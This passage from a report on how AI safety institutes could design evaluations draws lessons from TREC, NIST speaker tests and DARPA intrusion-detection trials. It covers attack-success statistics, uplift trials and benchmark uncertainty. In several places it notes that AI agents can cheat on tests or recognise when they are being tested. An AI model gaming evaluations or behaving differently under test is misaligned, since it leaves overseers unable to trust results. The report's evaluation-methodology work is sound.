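The order is the same in every column, but the number of dangerous models is zero, one or three, depending on a factor that the test did not measure. With 4,000 tasks, the institute would know the first column more precisely but still not know which of the others applied. To find out, it would have to search for the best prompts and tools itself, and it could never be sure that an attacker would not find better ones.

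Someone also has to justify the 50% threshold. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with CAISSI, has this problem. FedScoop reports that the benchmark is meant to help agencies determine how risky a model is in chemistry, but a score alone does not show how much harm a person could do with the model.

### Why TREC and the speaker evaluations lasted

Even if the older programs' rankings were valid, good design may not be the reason. People tend to study programs that survived. If 20 programs each had a 10% chance of ending in any year, regardless of quality, about two would last 20 years. Longevity is therefore weak evidence of good design. This objection does not undermine TREC's rankings, which researchers tested directly by having people judge the documents again and by adding later systems.

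TREC and the speaker evaluations also had easier material to work with, because they could distribute real newspaper articles and telephone calls, while Lincoln Laboratory had to simulate network traffic to protect privacy. But TREC's design had to cope with assessors who disagreed about which documents were relevant.

Steady funding is another plausible explanation. TREC cost about $1.5 million a year for most of its first two decades, and a program without such support cannot keep replacing its test items. However, DARPA both paid for the intrusion detection trials and commissioned the dataset that became TREC, so the difference can't simply be that TREC had a better sponsor.

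| | Intrusion detection | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor at the start | DARPA | DARPA, with NIST |
| Organizer | Lincoln Laboratory, at a university | NIST, a government measurement laboratory |
| Rounds | 2 | 34 by 2025 |
| Test material | Simulated traffic | Real documents |
| Reference answers | The laboratory's record of its own attacks | Human judgments |

The two programs differ in every row except the first, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

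The number of rounds probably mattered a lot. DARPA's speech tests and Lincoln Laboratory's intrusion detection trials both improved from one round to the next, but the intrusion detection trials stopped after two. More rounds would have given the laboratory a chance to remove the packet artifacts, but someone would have had to notice them first, and outsiders didn't publish the evidence until 2003.

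Changes within one program are better evidence about design than differences between programs, because the sponsor and organizer stay the same. TREC's pools worked well for its 1999 collection but missed many relevant documents in 2005, when the collection was about twice as large. TREC's governance did not prevent this, but it helped NIST find the problem, publish it and move on to other collections. The intrusion detection program had no way of doing that.

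The institutes do not need a precedent for some choices. For example, they have good reason to fix the measure in advance, because a developer in any field who can choose it after seeing the results will choose a flattering one. That reason would hold even if TREC had closed after two years.

### How the institutes' task differs

A search researcher wants to know which method works better on average, but a government worried about cyberattacks also has to consider rare successes. Suppose a model breaks into a certain network in 3% of attempts. It has a 69% chance of failing all 12 runs of a test, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At the median cost AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy range, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000. An institute would need about 99 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

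This makes danger much easier to find than to rule out. A single break-in proves that a model can do it, whereas repeated failures only put an upper limit on its success rate under the test conditions. NIST's list of open problems in measurement includes how to distinguish best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability, a question the older programs had little need to answer.

CAISI, the American institute, is also taking on work closer to product approval. According to NIST, its memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, will support AI evaluation during federal procurement, where a ranking alone is not enough.

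#### One model instead of many

An institute that tests one model before its release lacks the variety of systems that TREC's pooling depends on. It also has fewer participants looking for mistakes, and no other results from the same week to help it tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a broken test. Running the same test on a few older models partly solves these problems, and is easy if the institute has their weights.

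Other institutes can also help by showing how much a model's score depends on the evaluator. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science from nine countries and the European Union. These members could reverse the common task method by having many evaluators separately run the same test on one model.

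NIST is also developing an approach that largely gives up the common task. On August 7, 2026, it announced a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes four stages through which an organization builds an assessment around its own objectives rather than relying on a one-size-fits-all test. This could narrow Godfrey's gap, because a hospital would test what a hospital needs. But two organizations with different tests cannot easily compare their results.

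#### Subjects that respond to the test

AI agents, unlike speech recognizers, can cheat or recognize that they are being tested. Despite their worse reputation, the intrusion detection trials are a better precedent here than TREC, because they also involved an opponent. For the 1999 round, Lincoln Laboratory rebuilt old attacks to evade the systems it had tested the year before. This revealed weaknesses that more attacks of the usual kind would have missed. An institute can similarly try to break a model's safeguards, or build tasks that tempt the model to cheat.

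#### A faster pace

NIST's 1999 speaker evaluation took about four months from its published plan to its workshop. According to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and its successor, GLM-5.3, 59 days later, on August 14. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, so the assessment described Z.ai's latest model for only four weeks.

The tests also become outdated quickly. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete would grow almost sixfold between yearly tests. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. An institute can choose structured and verifiable tasks, but it cannot control how fast models improve.

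### Recent research on AI benchmarks

The older programs' rankings were reliable partly because organizers and outsiders kept checking them. Many AI benchmarks lack such checks. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They examined whether each paper defined what its benchmark was meant to measure, how it chose its tasks and whether its evidence supported its claims. They found contested definitions in many papers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether the top model is better or scored highest by chance.

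The review covers only what the papers reported, so a benchmark could be better than its documentation. Because the papers came from selective conferences, benchmarks that haven't been peer reviewed may well be worse. The checklist that Bean and colleagues provide for designers would help most with unclear definitions, since showing that a score predicts real behavior requires a separate study.

Statistical uncertainty is easier to fix. NIST AI 800-3 recommends generalized linear mixed models and demonstrates them on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. A simple version uses the same formula as CAISI's capability scale and treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a larger population of similar questions, so it can estimate how much a score would change with a new set of questions.

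Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets 60% right. If an evaluator treats the 1,000 answers as independent, the standard error is about 1.5 points. But if the model always answers a given question the same way, the repetitions add no information, and the standard error for new questions is about 4.9 points. A three-point lead over another model would be very weak evidence of a real difference. NIST found that mixed models often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

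Better statistics support conclusions only about questions similar to those in the test. NIST gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering math problems. It also warns that people generalize some evaluation results without justification. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026, on a CAISI draft, AI 800-2, which states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. For AITE, NIST's *FAQs* similarly call it essential that test data reflect the actual application. When the application is an attack, that usually means studying a person using the model.

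### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the amount by which AI help improves what people can do. To measure it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI model and compare the two groups:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

The older programs offer little guidance on studying uplift driven by superintelligence (SI), because they scored systems and not the people who used them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to such studies, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), on November 24. CAISSI is accepting comments until February 22, 2027, so the draft's recommendations may still change.

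Medicine and psychology have more relevant experience. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, draw on those fields, economics and software engineering. They adopt four kinds of validity from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell:

- Statistical conclusion validity means that the data are good enough to show whether the groups differ.
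- Internal validity means that the model caused the difference.
- Construct validity means that the tasks and measures represent what the researchers want to study.
- External validity means that the result holds for other people, settings and models.

Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle, covering transparency, repeatability and verification. This is close to what TREC and the speaker evaluations did well. But construct validity is a particular problem for trials with dangerous subject matter. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so they have to use a harmless substitute and argue that it requires the same skills.

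Trials also need many people. Suppose 30 of 100 volunteers succeed with a model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22, and the model may be useless or may double the success rate. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would require about 570 people per group. An institute can run a model on 400 tasks in far less time than it would take to recruit that many people.

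The choice of comparison group can hide a gradual rise in danger. If the control group may use last year's model, the trial measures only what the new model adds. Suppose six successive models each raise the success rate by 5 percentage points, taking it from 20% to 50%. Trials of each model with 100 people per group would probably miss every increase. A control group with no AI would show the whole rise, but it would not accurately represent what people can already do without the new model. Researchers could include both groups, but they would need to recruit more people.

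For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such studies and found methodological difficulties at every stage, from design to use of the results. They describe solutions including standard libraries of tasks and versioned evaluation infrastructure, both of which resemble what TREC built for search. With shared tasks, researchers could compare trials, and with versions they could tell whether a result changed because the model or the test was different. Sixteen interviews are enough to identify common problems but not to show which solutions work.

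An institute cannot run a large trial every 59 days, but it could run a few and use benchmark rankings to apply the results to other models. If a trial shows that a model gives an attacker little help, models that rank below it on a closely related benchmark are probably no more dangerous. If the tested model is dangerous, models that rank above it probably are too. The institute could not infer anything from the ranking about a model that ranks above a safe one or below a dangerous one. Even the first two inferences can fail if models have different strengths, as GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 do, so the benchmark has to test the same kind of work as the trial.

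### Which design choices carry over

In the table, "fully" means that the reason for a choice applies to AI safety institutes as well as it did to the older programs. "Partly" means that the choice helps but leaves a serious problem unsolved.

| Design choice | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the measure and settings before testing | Fully | Anyone who can choose them afterward can make a result look better. |
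| Keep a permanent organizer with steady funding | Fully | Tests wear out quickly, and someone has to find faults and replace test items. |
| Name a custodian for released tests | Fully | Outsiders will keep using and copying old tests whatever their subject. |
| Run a deliberately crude system to look for artifacts | Fully | If a program without the ability can pass, the task does not measure the ability. |
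| Restrict claims about what scores mean | Fully | Companies can advertise a good score as proof of safety, which the tests do not provide. |
| Use new or sequestered test items | Partly | Hidden items prevent contamination, but a model can still cheat or recognize the test. |
| Rerun old systems on new tests | Partly | Institutes can keep open-weight models, but need a developer's cooperation for closed ones. |
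| Give every entrant a common task | Partly | A shared test allows comparisons, but an unreleased model may need tests of its own. |
| Publish methods, results and used test items | Partly | Outsiders can find errors, but some items and working attacks would help criminals. |
| Let participants run their own systems | Not | A developer with a strong reason to pass would control the settings and the records. |
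| Build reference answers by pooling | Not | A single model supplies too little variety, and many agent tasks have an outcome that software can check. |
| Test once a year | Not | A developer may release several new models between rounds. |
| Rely on rankings alone | Not | The lowest-ranked model may still be above the danger threshold. |
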